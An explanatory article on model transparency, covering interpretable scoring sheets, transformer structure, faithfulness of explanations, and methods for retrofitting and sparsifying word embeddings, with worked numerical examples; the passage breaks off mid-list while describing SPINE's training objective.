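# Replacing opaque models with transparent ones: retrofitted embeddings, interpretable substitutes and their cost

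## What does it mean to replace an opaque model with a transparent one?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs fit a set of examples, and the trained function then makes predictions about new cases. Some models are small enough to write on an index card, but others contain millions or billions of weights, and a person who read them all would still know almost nothing about why a given input leads to a given output. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. A model is transparent to the extent that a person can read and check some stated part of its computation. Much research tries to replace opaque models, or parts of them, with transparent ones.

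### A scoring sheet and a neural network

Critically ill patients can have seizures without visible convulsions. Only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, shows these seizures, and few hospitals can afford to monitor everyone around the clock. *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) presented the 2HELPS2B score, a six-item sheet for estimating who is at risk.

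| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| A history of seizures | 1 |
| Periodic discharges or rhythmic slow waves, mainly on one side | 1 |
| Any repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| Isolated epilepsy-like spikes | 1 |

*BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring*, a review of one of these EEG patterns, lists the seizure risk as about 5% for a total of 0, then 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% for totals of 1 to 5, and above 95% for 6 or 7. A patient with past seizures and brief rhythmic bursts scores 3, so the risk is 50%. If a nurse finds that the seizure history came from another patient's file, she subtracts one point and gets a risk of 27%.

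A learning algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the sheet's items and points from 5,427 monitoring sessions. RiskSLIM produces accurate scoring systems with few terms, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures* explains. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Hanselle, Heid and colleagues, 2024) defines a scoring system as a model that checks a set of features, adds points for each one present and compares the total with a threshold. Doctors at other hospitals can test such a sheet by hand. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on routine recordings from a Taiwanese hospital, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. Seizures followed 12% of the recordings that scored 1 and all of those that scored 4 or more, though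 only five recordings scored that high.

A neural network could do the same job from the raw EEG signal. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. A layer that takes in 1,000 numbers and puts out 1,000 has a million weights. A person doing one multiplication a second would need eleven and a half days of nonstop work to get through that layer for one patient. They would still not know what the weights mean, because none has a label like "history of seizures".

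Secrecy can also make a model opaque. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret, but Rudin infers from the documentation that people could read the formula if the company published it. Publishing a large neural network would help much less, because the size and form of its computation make it hard to understand. The methods below deal with this kind of opacity.

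### Words as lists of numbers

Neural networks compute with numbers, so text has to become numbers first. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, a sentence or some other input. *Natural Language Processing* (Singh, 2024) describes one way to make word vectors, which starts from a table with a row and a column for every word. Each cell holds the number of times the row word occurs near the column word, say within four words on either side. Each row is the vector for its word, and words with similar uses end up with similar rows.

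To compare two vectors v and w, one can multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. This is the dot product, v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … . It favours long vectors, and frequent words have long vectors. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing by both lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|), where |v| = √(v₁² + v₂² + …).

The cosine runs from −1 to 1, and is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose three columns count how often each word appears near "cup", "milk" and "road", and the rows are cocoa (2, 1, 0), coffee (20, 10, 0) and truck (3, 0, 30). The dot product puts coffee closer to truck (60) than to cocoa (50), only because "truck" is common. The cosine correctly puts coffee closer to cocoa (exactly 1) than to truck (0.09).

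Count tables are very large and consist mostly of zeros. Newer methods, such as word2vec, learn short vectors of perhaps a few hundred numbers, nearly all of them nonzero. These vectors work better in most applications, but nobody can say in advance what a given coordinate means, whereas in the toy table the third coordinate of "truck" means "occurs near *road*". The cosine between two learned vectors is still informative.

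### Inside a transformer

The language models behind current chatbots are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron, the older name for a plain neural network). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of these models, write the work of layer ℓ in two lines, leaving out a rescaling step:

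h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream, a running vector for each token position. Components read from it and add their output to it.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head computes three short vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the second position's value the head adds to the first. In "Ana put down the cup because she", a head can use this to bring information about "Ana" to the position of "she". An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Barez and colleagues describe MLP layers as where models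 often transform features and retrieve facts.

After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final vector into output logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The software then picks the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Since every component only adds to the residual stream, the final vector is the initial embedding plus everything the attention and MLP layers contributed. Researchers can therefore replace one MLP layer with another component that writes nearly the same numbers. This additive structure does not make the numbers readable, though, because a single neuron, which is one entry in the long list of numbers inside an MLP layer, often responds to several unrelated concepts. A popular hypothesis is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to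 share neurons, but Barez and colleagues stress that nobody has established this for large language models. When researchers manage to trace a behaviour to a small set of connected components, they call that set a circuit.

### Lipton's three senses of "transparent"

By the mid-2010s, many papers called their models interpretable, but few explained what they meant by it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguished three properties that "transparent" might refer to.

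Simulatability, the strictest form of transparency, requires that a person be able to take the input and the weights and work through every calculation up to the prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability requires that each input, weight and calculation have its own intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but no comparable guarantee exists for deep networks.

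The seizure sheet is simulatable and, to a neurologist, also decomposable. A large transformer has none of the three properties. But a model's type alone doesn't determine whether it has them. Lipton points out that a linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The size of a decision tree also depends on what one counts, since the whole tree can be huge while the path that one case takes through it is short. Even a decomposable model can be misread. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so the meaning of that weight is less certain than it looks.

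Later authors have used the terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used overview, treats the properties as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A sheet with five items labelled X1 to X5 is simulatable, because it takes a minute to work through, but it is not decomposable, because its parts have no meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies algorithmic transparency to the finished model rather than the training procedure, and requires only that the mathematical process from input to output be open to scrutiny. Taken literally, this definition would include any transformer with published weights, which seems too broad to be useful.

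### What one can do about an opaque model

There are roughly five options, and they differ in how much of the original survives.

- Adjust the representations. The embeddings stay in use, but somebody reworks them to fit human knowledge. Retrofitting, for instance, moves the vectors of words closer together when a dictionary-like database links their meanings.
- Train a transparent copy. The opaque model labels a large number of inputs, and a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, learns to reproduce those labels. The copy can replace the original or merely serve as a guide to it.
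- Train a transparent model from the start, on the original data, as with the seizure sheet. For language models, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, propose a test of whether such a design is the real thing: the readable components must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output.
- Swap single components. Most of the network stays as it was, and more readable parts that imitate the old ones take over from, say, its MLP layers.
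- Leave the model alone and explain it. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model that somebody produces afterwards, without changing the model.

Lipton's list of post-hoc explanations includes verbal justifications from a second model, pictures of what a network has learned, maps of the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive, and similar past cases ("this tumour resembles these others"). These explanations let the original model keep all its predictive power, but, as Lipton also saw, people may end up optimising them to placate the reader. The options overlap, since a transparent copy is itself a post-hoc explanation if the original stays in use.

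### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Judging any of these options requires three measures that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often a model's output is correct. Fidelity is how often a copy, or a network with swapped parts, gives the same output as the original. Faithfulness is whether an explanation describes the computation the model actually performs.

An example from Rudin, with numbers added here for illustration, shows how accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness differ. An opaque model uses age and criminal record to predict which of 100 released prisoners will be arrested again. It is right about 70 of them, so its accuracy is 70%. A simple copy predicts from race, which correlates with age and criminal record in the data, and gives the same answer as the original for 90 people, so its fidelity is 90%. The copy's accuracy must be between 60% and 80%, because exactly one of the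 two models is right in each of the ten disagreements. The copy is unfaithful as an explanation ("the model predicts arrest because this person is black"), since the original never uses race.

Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She argues that the conclusion did not follow, but she cannot show that it was false because the COMPAS formula is secret.

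Comparing predictions can show that a transparent copy is wrong about the original model in a particular case, but it cannot show that the copy is right about the original's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Asking people whether an explanation seems good does not help, because that measures plausibility, and a judge who trusts a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a risk score may be worse off than one with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg are equally suspicious of models whose designers call them inherently interpretable. Many researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of a network's decisions until experiments cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation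 of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, so they prefer to ask how faithful it is and for which inputs.

Rudin calls the common belief that transparent models must be less accurate than opaque ones a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. Gao and colleagues think that built-in constraints may still limit the performance of language models, so whether transparency reduces performance needs to be tested on each kind of task.

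## How does retrofitting fit word vectors to a semantic lexicon?

A word's contexts are only a loose guide to its meaning. "East" and "west" appear in nearly the same sentences, so they get nearly the same vectors, and so do "expensive" and "inexpensive". Thesauruses are a better guide, and several exist in machine-readable form as semantic lexicons, which are databases of relations between word meanings. *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons* (Faruqui, Dodge et al., 2014) introduced retrofitting, which moves each word's trained vector closer to the vectors of the words a lexicon links it to. The method requires only the vectors and the lexicon, not the text or program used to train the vectors.

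### From a lexicon to a graph

Retrofitting first turns the lexicon into a graph, with a node for each word and an edge between any two words that the lexicon relates. The meaning of an edge depends heavily on the lexicon.

WordNet is a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links them to more general words (hypernyms) and more specific ones (hyponyms), so "dog" has links to "canine", "animal" and "puppy". Faruqui and colleagues made two graphs from it, one with about 305,000 synonym edges and another with about 935,000 edges that include synonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms. The Paraphrase Database (PPDB) was built automatically from translated texts. If translators render both "jailed" and "imprisoned" as the same foreign word, the two probably mean the same thing. PPDB comes in several sizes, and the larger ones contain more mistakes. The retrofitting experiments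 used a version with about 103,000 words and 375,000 edges. FrameNet groups words by the kind of situation they describe. "Push", "raise" and "growth" all belong to a frame about changing position on a scale, so edges connect all three, even though "push" and "growth" are not synonyms.

### The averaging rule

Write q̂ᵢ for the original vector of word i and qᵢ for its new vector. Retrofitting looks for new vectors that make this sum small:

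Ψ = Σᵢ [ αᵢ |qᵢ − q̂ᵢ|² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ |qᵢ − qⱼ|² ]

where j runs over the words with an edge to i. The α term penalises moving a word away from where the text statistics put it. The β term penalises distance between linked words. With no α term, every connected group of words would collapse into a single point, and with no β term nothing would move.

Setting the derivative for one word's vector to zero, while holding the others still, gives the update:

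qᵢ = (αᵢ q̂ᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ qⱼ) / (αᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ)

Faruqui and colleagues set every α to 1 and every β to 1 divided by the number of edges at word i. The neighbours' weights then add up to 1, so each update sets the word's vector halfway between its original vector and the average of its neighbours' current vectors. The program goes through the vocabulary about ten times, after which the vectors hardly move. This takes around five seconds for 100,000 words with 300-dimensional vectors.

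Suppose "jailed" starts at (1, 0), "imprisoned" starts at (0, 1), and the only edge is between them. The first pass moves "jailed" to (1/2, 1/2) and then "imprisoned" to (1/4, 3/4). The second pass moves them to (5/8, 3/8) and (5/16, 11/16). They settle at (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8. These final vectors do not minimise the published objective, because the objective counts the edge from both ends and the update counts it once. The exact minimum is at (3/5, 2/5) and (2/5, 3/5), with a cosine of about 0.92, so the program pulls linked words together more weakly than the formula implies. This matters little, since the values of α and β were a reasonable guess that nobody had tuned.

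The rule is easy to audit because every retrofitted vector is a weighted average of original vectors, and anyone can work out the weights. In the example, the new vector for "jailed" is two thirds its original vector and one third the original vector for "imprisoned". In a larger graph, half of the weight stays at the word itself, a quarter is spread over paths of one edge, an eighth over paths of two edges, and so on, with some of those paths leading back to the starting word. If a word has moved to an implausible position, a user can find the edges responsible, delete them and run the program again.

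### What improved and what got worse

Faruqui and colleagues tested four sets of English vectors on six tasks. Three tasks compare the cosines of word pairs with human similarity ratings, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The fourth uses 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL English exam, such as whether "rug" is closest to "sofa", "ottoman", "carpet" or "hallway". The fifth asks for analogies between word forms, such as the word that relates to "swimming" as "walked" does to "walking". The sixth classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative using the average of their word vectors. The table gives the results for skip-gram vectors trained with word2vec on 100 billion words of news, with correlations multiplied by 100.

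| Test | Before | PPDB | WordNet synonyms | WordNet, all links | FrameNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, 3,000 pairs (MEN) | 67.8 | +5.4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | −3.2 |
| Similarity, 65 pairs (RG-65) | 72.8 | +3.5 | +3.9 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Similarity, 353 pairs (WS-353) | 65.6 | +4.4 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −4.9 |
| TOEFL synonyms | 85.3 | +10.7 | +9.3 | +9.3 | +1.3 |
| Word-form analogies | 73.9 | −2.3 | −13.6 | −10.7 | −7.3 |
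| Film-review sentiment | 81.2 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

The largest gain is on synonyms, as expected, because the method pulls synonyms together. That gain of 10.7 points is only eight or nine questions out of 80. The sentiment result is better evidence that the vectors became more useful for a different task, but the gains there are small. The largest sentiment gain in the study was 1.6 points, for PPDB with GloVe vectors (another popular set, built from co-occurrence counts).

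The drop in accuracy on analogies is large. To solve an analogy, the program takes the vector for "walked", subtracts "walking", adds "swimming" and looks for the nearest word. This works only if the difference between the "-ing" form and the past tense is about the same for every verb. Retrofitting moves each word towards its own synonyms, which makes those differences less consistent. Faruqui and colleagues attribute the drop to adding semantic information to vectors used for a syntactic task. They attribute FrameNet's poor results to its abstract frames, which can group words as distantly related as "push" and "growth".

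Retrofitting helped weaker vectors more. A set with only 50 numbers per word, trained on a billion words, rose from 60.8 to 73.9 on the TOEFL questions with PPDB and even gained 5.3 points on analogies. Retrofitting also raised similarity scores in German (53.4 to 60.3), French (46.7 to 60.6) and Spanish (54.0 to 59.1), on one small test per language.

Elango and Prasad (2020), in *Introducing Inter-Relatedness between Wikipedia Articles in Explicit Semantic Analysis*, repeated most of these experiments and got similar results. In their run, retrofitting GloVe to WordNet synonyms lowered its analogy score by 11.3 points, compared with 12.4 in the original. For skip-gram with PPDB, however, they found a gain of 3.5 points on analogies instead of a loss. The original results also list the same six FrameNet changes for two different sets of vectors. The new similarity figures match those listed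 for one set, so the row for the other is probably a copying mistake.

Faruqui and colleagues also tried two ways of using the lexicon during training, on a smaller corpus of 360 million words. One added a penalty on the distance between linked words to the training objective, and the other paused training at intervals to apply the averaging rule. Retrofitting after training beat both on two of the similarity tests and on analogies, where it gained 14.7 points and the best alternative gained 4.8. Pausing at intervals did better on the other three tests, at least with the interval that suited each test, so the two approaches look about equal on performance. Retrofitting also scored higher on all six tests than an earlier joint-training method by Yu and Dredze, but that method had done worse than ordinary training on five of them. The practical advantage of retrofitting is that it works on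 any vectors, including those whose training program is unavailable.

### Pushing antonyms apart

Retrofitting can pull words together but has no way to push them apart. In GloVe, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", which is a serious problem for a program that books restaurants. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, added antonyms to the method. Their procedure, counter-fitting, measures distance as d = 1 − cosine and adds up three kinds of cost:

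- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes them apart until they are perpendicular;
- for each pair of synonyms, d itself, which pulls them together;
- for each pair of words that started out within a distance of 0.2, max(0, d − the old d), which discourages old neighbours from drifting apart.

An optimiser then adjusts the vectors in small steps to lower the total, which takes under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

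The main test was SimLex-999, a list of 999 word pairs. Raters were told to score similarity and ignore mere association, so "book" and "read" get a low score. GloVe's correlation with the ratings was 0.41. Retrofitting raised it to 0.53 and counter-fitting to 0.58. PPDB synonyms alone brought GloVe to 0.46, while WordNet antonyms alone brought it to 0.52, so most of what GloVe lacked on this test seems to have been information about opposites. Counter-fitting also repaired eight of 17 bad errors in another set of vectors, even though five of those eight pairs were in neither lexicon.

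Mrkšić and colleagues then used the vectors in dialogue state tracking, the part of a booking system that works out what the user wants. They treated all the possible values of a field as antonyms, so "Chinese" and "Indian" became opposites when choosing food. The two words are not ordinarily antonyms, and treating them that way makes sense only for this application. The "human knowledge" in these methods is therefore whatever list of pairs someone decides to supply. A tracker for restaurants scored 68.6% without a dictionary of rephrasings, 72.5% with one derived from GloVe and 73.4% with one from the counter-fitted vectors. For tourist information, the scores were 60.5%, 60.9% and 62.8%.

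Counter-fitting treats each pair of words on its own. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues, 2017) introduced a successor, Attract-Repel, which compares each pair with other words in a small batch of pairs. For the synonyms "intelligent" and "brilliant", it finds the other word in the batch that is nearest to each of them, and it requires the synonyms to be closer to each other than to those neighbours by a margin of 0.6. Suppose the synonyms have a dot product of 0.7, and "intelligent" has a dot product of 0.5 with its nearest neighbour. The loss for that side of the pair is max(0, 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.7) = 0.4, so the next step pulls the synonyms together and pushes the neighbour away. For antonyms the procedure is reversed, and the loss is zero once they are further from each other than from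 the furthest other words in the batch. A last term pulls every vector back towards its original position, but its weight is only one billionth, so starting from the original vectors probably does more to preserve the old information.

On a re-scored version of SimLex-999, English GloVe vectors originally scored 0.32, compared with 0.50 after counter-fitting and 0.65 after Attract-Repel. Adding translation pairs from German, Italian and Russian raised the score to 0.71. Translations help because two English words that share a translation are likely to be synonyms, even if no English lexicon lists them as synonyms. Translation pairs also helped languages with no synonym lists of their own. Tying Croatian vectors to English ones raised the Croatian score from 0.21 to 0.62.

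Mrkšić and colleagues also ran Attract-Repel on random vectors, which contain no information from text. Using only English synonyms and antonyms, it raised their SimLex-999 score from 0.01 to 0.54, well above the 0.32 of ordinary GloVe vectors. Much of the success on SimLex-999 must therefore come from the lexicon containing the test words, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the method handles words that the lexicon lacks.

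### Reaching words that the lexicon lacks

All the methods above leave the vector of a word with no links unchanged, or nearly so, and most words have no links. Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2018) found in *Post-Specialisation* that their synonym and antonym lists covered 16.6% of the vocabulary of one popular set of vectors, but 93.7% of the words in SimLex-999.

Post-specialisation uses the words in the lexicon to learn how to move the vectors of words outside it. It first runs Attract-Repel, which gives each word in the lexicon a new vector. A neural network with five hidden layers then learns to predict the new vector from the old one. The training loss penalises the network unless its prediction is closer, by a margin, to the correct new vector than to the new vectors of 25 other words. The trained network then computes new vectors for all the words outside the lexicon, while the rest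 keep their Attract-Repel vectors.

To test this fairly, Vulić and colleagues deleted every lexicon entry that involved a test word, so the network had to predict the vector of every test word. The table shows their results for GloVe with and without this restriction. In the text simplification task, a program replaces difficult words with easier synonyms, and the score is the share of difficult words it replaces with a word that people had also suggested.

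| Task | Original vectors | Attract-Repel | With post-specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999, entries for test words deleted | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.603 |
| SimLex-999, full lexicon | 0.408 | 0.690 | 0.705 |
| Dialogue tracking, entries for test words deleted | 79.7% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Dialogue tracking, full lexicon | 79.7% | 81.7% | 83.5% |
| Text simplification, full lexicon | 66.0% | 67.6% | 72.3% |

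With the full lexicon, the network adds almost nothing on SimLex-999, where the lexicon covers nearly every word. It adds more on the practical tasks, where the lexicon covers a smaller share of the words. In the dialogue data, 36.3% of the words were missing from the lexicon. These practical gains are the best evidence in this line of work that fitting vectors to a lexicon does more than improve scores on similarity benchmarks like SimLex-999.

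The network is also less transparent than the original method. The averaging rule shows why a word moved in a particular direction, but nobody can tell this from the network when it moves an unlisted word. A linear map, which is a single table of weights, is simpler. With GloVe, it achieved about 70% of the network's gain on SimLex-999 when the test words had no entries, scoring 0.548 against 0.603. With the other two sets of vectors, it achieved less than half of the network's gain.

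Glavaš and Vulić (2018), in *Explicit Retrofitting of Distributional Word Vectors*, skip the Attract-Repel stage and train a network on the lexicon directly. They turn each entry into target distances. Synonyms such as "bright" and "light" should end up at a cosine distance of 0, and antonyms at 2, the maximum. They also pair each word in an entry with its four nearest neighbours in the original space ("bright" with "sunset", for example), and these pairs should stay about as far apart as they were. The network learns a function that moves vectors to meet these targets, and a penalty keeps it from moving any vector too far. The 1.4 million training entries contain only 57,320 different words. Glavaš and Vulić report large gains over the original vectors on word similarity, text simplification and dialogue tracking. In their conference slides, they treat the similarity scores as an optimistic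 bound when the lexicon covers 99% of the test words and a pessimistic bound when it covers none. They take their realistic estimate from the practical tasks, where coverage is 57% to 59%.

Since the network takes only a vector as input, it can also process vectors from another language if the two languages share a vector space. Glavaš and Vulić used this property to transfer an English-trained network to German, Italian and Croatian. *Adversarial Propagation and Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer of Word Vector Specialization* (2018) likewise extends post-specialisation to languages with no lexicon. It also adds adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the predicted vectors from real Attract-Repel vectors.

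Jo and Choi (2018), in *Extrofitting*, adjust the vectors of the whole vocabulary without a neural network. They add a coordinate to each vector, set to the average of its other coordinates, and then replace that value with the group's average for all words in a synonym group. Linear discriminant analysis then finds a projection that keeps members of a group close together and different groups far apart. The projection also removes the extra coordinate. It applies to every word, so the vectors of words missing from the lexicon change too. With 300-number GloVe vectors and WordNet, extrofitting scored higher than retrofitting on two similarity tests (0.571 against 0.523 on WS-353) and lower on two others (0.435 against 0.470 on SimLex-999). It does nothing about antonyms, and "hate" was still among the three nearest neighbours of "love".

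### Does retrofitting make a vector readable?

Fitting vectors to human knowledge does not make their individual coordinates meaningful to a human, unless they already were. The retrofitting objective contains only distances between vectors. Rotating the whole space preserves these distances, so retrofitting the rotated vectors gives the same result as retrofitting first and rotating afterwards. But a rotation mixes the coordinates, so a method that works equally well in every rotation cannot attach a meaning to any particular coordinate. The same is true of counter-fitting and Attract-Repel, which use only distances, cosines and dot products.

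Retrofitting makes a word's neighbourhood easier to interpret. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" make sense, and under plain retrofitting, a reader can trace the lexicon's edges to see why a word moved. This transparency is modest because it applies only to the correction, and the original vector, learned from text statistics, remains as opaque as before.

But if the coordinates already have labels, averaging preserves them. In a table of co-occurrence counts, for instance, a retrofitted entry in the "road" column mixes the word's count with those of its neighbours. Elango and Prasad did something similar with Wikipedia articles, using hyperlinks between articles in place of the lexicon. Each article's vector has one coordinate per word, which gives that word's weight in the article. They saw an average improvement of about 2% on word similarity. Producing labelled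 coordinates in the first place requires a different kind of method.

### After fixed word vectors

Retrofitting assumes that each word has one vector, which was always awkward for ambiguous words. Mrkšić and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about Iceland and may mean the country or the British supermarket chain. From about 2018, language models such as ELMo and BERT replaced fixed vectors in most applications. These models compute a new vector each time a word occurs, based on the surrounding sentence, so there is no finished table of word meanings to adjust.

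Shi, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Retrofitting Contextualized Word Embeddings with Paraphrases*, adapted the idea to ELMo. They found that ELMo's vector for a word could change drastically when the rest of the sentence was paraphrased. To reduce this variation, they learned an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection) of the model's input vectors that makes a word's output vectors more similar across paraphrases. A rotation would achieve nothing in ordinary retrofitting, but here the vectors feed into a network with fixed weights, so rotating them changes the output. They reported improvements on sentence classification and inference tasks.

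Lauscher, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *Specializing Unsupervised Pretraining Models for Word-Level Semantic Similarity*, returned to using the lexicon during training. BERT learns by filling in missing words and by judging whether one sentence follows another. Their version, LIBERT, also learns to recognise pairs of words with a relation such as synonymy. LIBERT did better than a BERT trained without this third task on nine of the ten tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and equally well on the tenth. Training this way spreads the lexicon's influence over the weights of the whole network, so nobody can trace it back to single entries, which was possible with the averaging rule.

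## Can each coordinate of an embedding be given a meaning?

Retrofitting moves a word's vector but leaves its coordinates unlabelled. A classifier that uses embeddings gives each coordinate a weight. A large weight on coordinate 118 does not help explain the classifier's predictions unless somebody knows what that coordinate stands for.

### Why the axes are arbitrary

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one measuring food and the other transport. The table shows three made-up words before and after a rotation that sends each point (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

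| Word | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| pear | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| truck | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| milkman | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |

In both columns, the cosine is 20/25 = 0.8 for "pear" and "milkman", 0.6 for "truck" and "milkman", and 0 for "pear" and "truck". But the labels no longer fit, because "milkman" now has a first coordinate of 0 and all three words have a high second coordinate.

The same holds in 300 dimensions, because a rotation R does not change a dot product: (Rv) · (Rw) = v · w. GloVe is trained only to make the dot products between word vectors and context vectors match the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, so its training, like retrofitting, favours no particular axes.

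Some methods do single out particular axes. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to compress a table of counts, orders its axes by how much of the variation in the data each captures, but this doesn't make them readable. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, give the example of "pear", whose nearest neighbours in an SVD space are "mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon". But on the coordinate where "pear" has its largest value, the top words are "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search".

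One could also rotate the embedding to look for more interpretable axes. However, *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2018) cites a result showing that if interpretability means tight clustering along each axis, a rotation can only redistribute it among the axes. Most methods therefore do more than rotate. They either impose a condition that favours some axes over others or take names for the axes from outside the embedding.

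### Vectors that are mostly zeros

When psychologists ask people to list the properties of an object, they get about 10 to 20 per object, nearly all of them positive. Nobody mentions that dogs lack wheels. Murphy and colleagues wanted word vectors with the same character, so their method, non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), gives each word a few positive coordinates and sets the rest to zero. It takes a vector xᵢ of co-occurrence statistics for each word and minimises

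Σᵢ [ |xᵢ − aᵢD|² + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ], with every aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and no row of D longer than 1.

The rows of D are patterns shared by the whole vocabulary, and the new embedding aᵢ lists how much of each pattern to use in reconstructing word i's original embedding. The λ term penalizes every unit of weight, so a pattern gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. The limit on D stops the algorithm from avoiding the penalty by using tiny weights on huge patterns. Rotating the new embeddings would generally produce negative numbers and turn zeros into nonzero values, so this objective, unlike GloVe's, depends on the choice of axes.

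With 1,000 patterns, each word uses 51 on average. The largest weight for "pear" (0.84) is on a coordinate whose top words include "raspberry", "peach" and "mango". It has smaller weights on a coordinate for plural fruits and on one for trees ("birch", "fir", "spruce").

To check that such examples are typical, Murphy and colleagues used the word intrusion test, which other researchers had devised for topic models. They took the five words with the highest values on a coordinate and added an intruder, a word that ranks in the bottom half on that coordinate but in the top 10% on another. One set was "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony", "quickly" and "toilet". Three online workers tried to pick out the intruder, and the majority answer was used. With 300 coordinates, workers found the intruder 92% of the time for NNSE and 46% for SVD, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

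The test covers only the top of each ranking, so it doesn't show what a middling value means. Workers can also pass it for the wrong reason. Since "quickly" is the only adverb in its set, a worker could spot it without noticing that the other words are parts of a house.

NNSE and SVD reached similar peak scores on similarity, categorisation and synonym tests, and in predicting brain activity from word meanings. But on the word tests, SVD peaked at 200 to 300 coordinates, whereas NNSE needed at least 1,000. NNSE's intrusion score was highest at 300 coordinates, so its most readable version did not perform best on the word tests.

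*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applies nearly the same objective to finished vectors such as GloVe and lengthens them from 300 coordinates to 3,000. One version allows negative values, while another forbids them and then changes every nonzero value to 1. Over 90% of the entries in the new vectors are zero. Judges' accuracy on a five-word intrusion test rose from 57% to 71%, and average performance over seven tasks rose by 4.2 points.

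Much of the gain probably comes from the vectors' extra length, which gave the classifiers more features to work with, so the gain doesn't show that clarity improves performance. Faruqui and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of making vectors sparse without lengthening them. The average score fell from 71.0 to 69.0 with one and 69.8 with the other, whereas the long vectors averaged 75.2.

### SPINE and the price of readable coordinates

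Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, replaced the recipe with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. The network turns a 300-number word vector x into 1,000 numbers z, each clipped to lie between 0 and 1, and then reconstructs x from z. The vector z is the new embedding. During training, the program adds random noise to the input and minimises the sum of three terms:

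- the reconstruction error, |x − x̃|², where x̃ is the network's attempt at x;
- for each coordinate, max(0, m − 0.15)², where m is its average value over the vocabulary;
- for each word, the sum of z(1 − z) over its coordinates.

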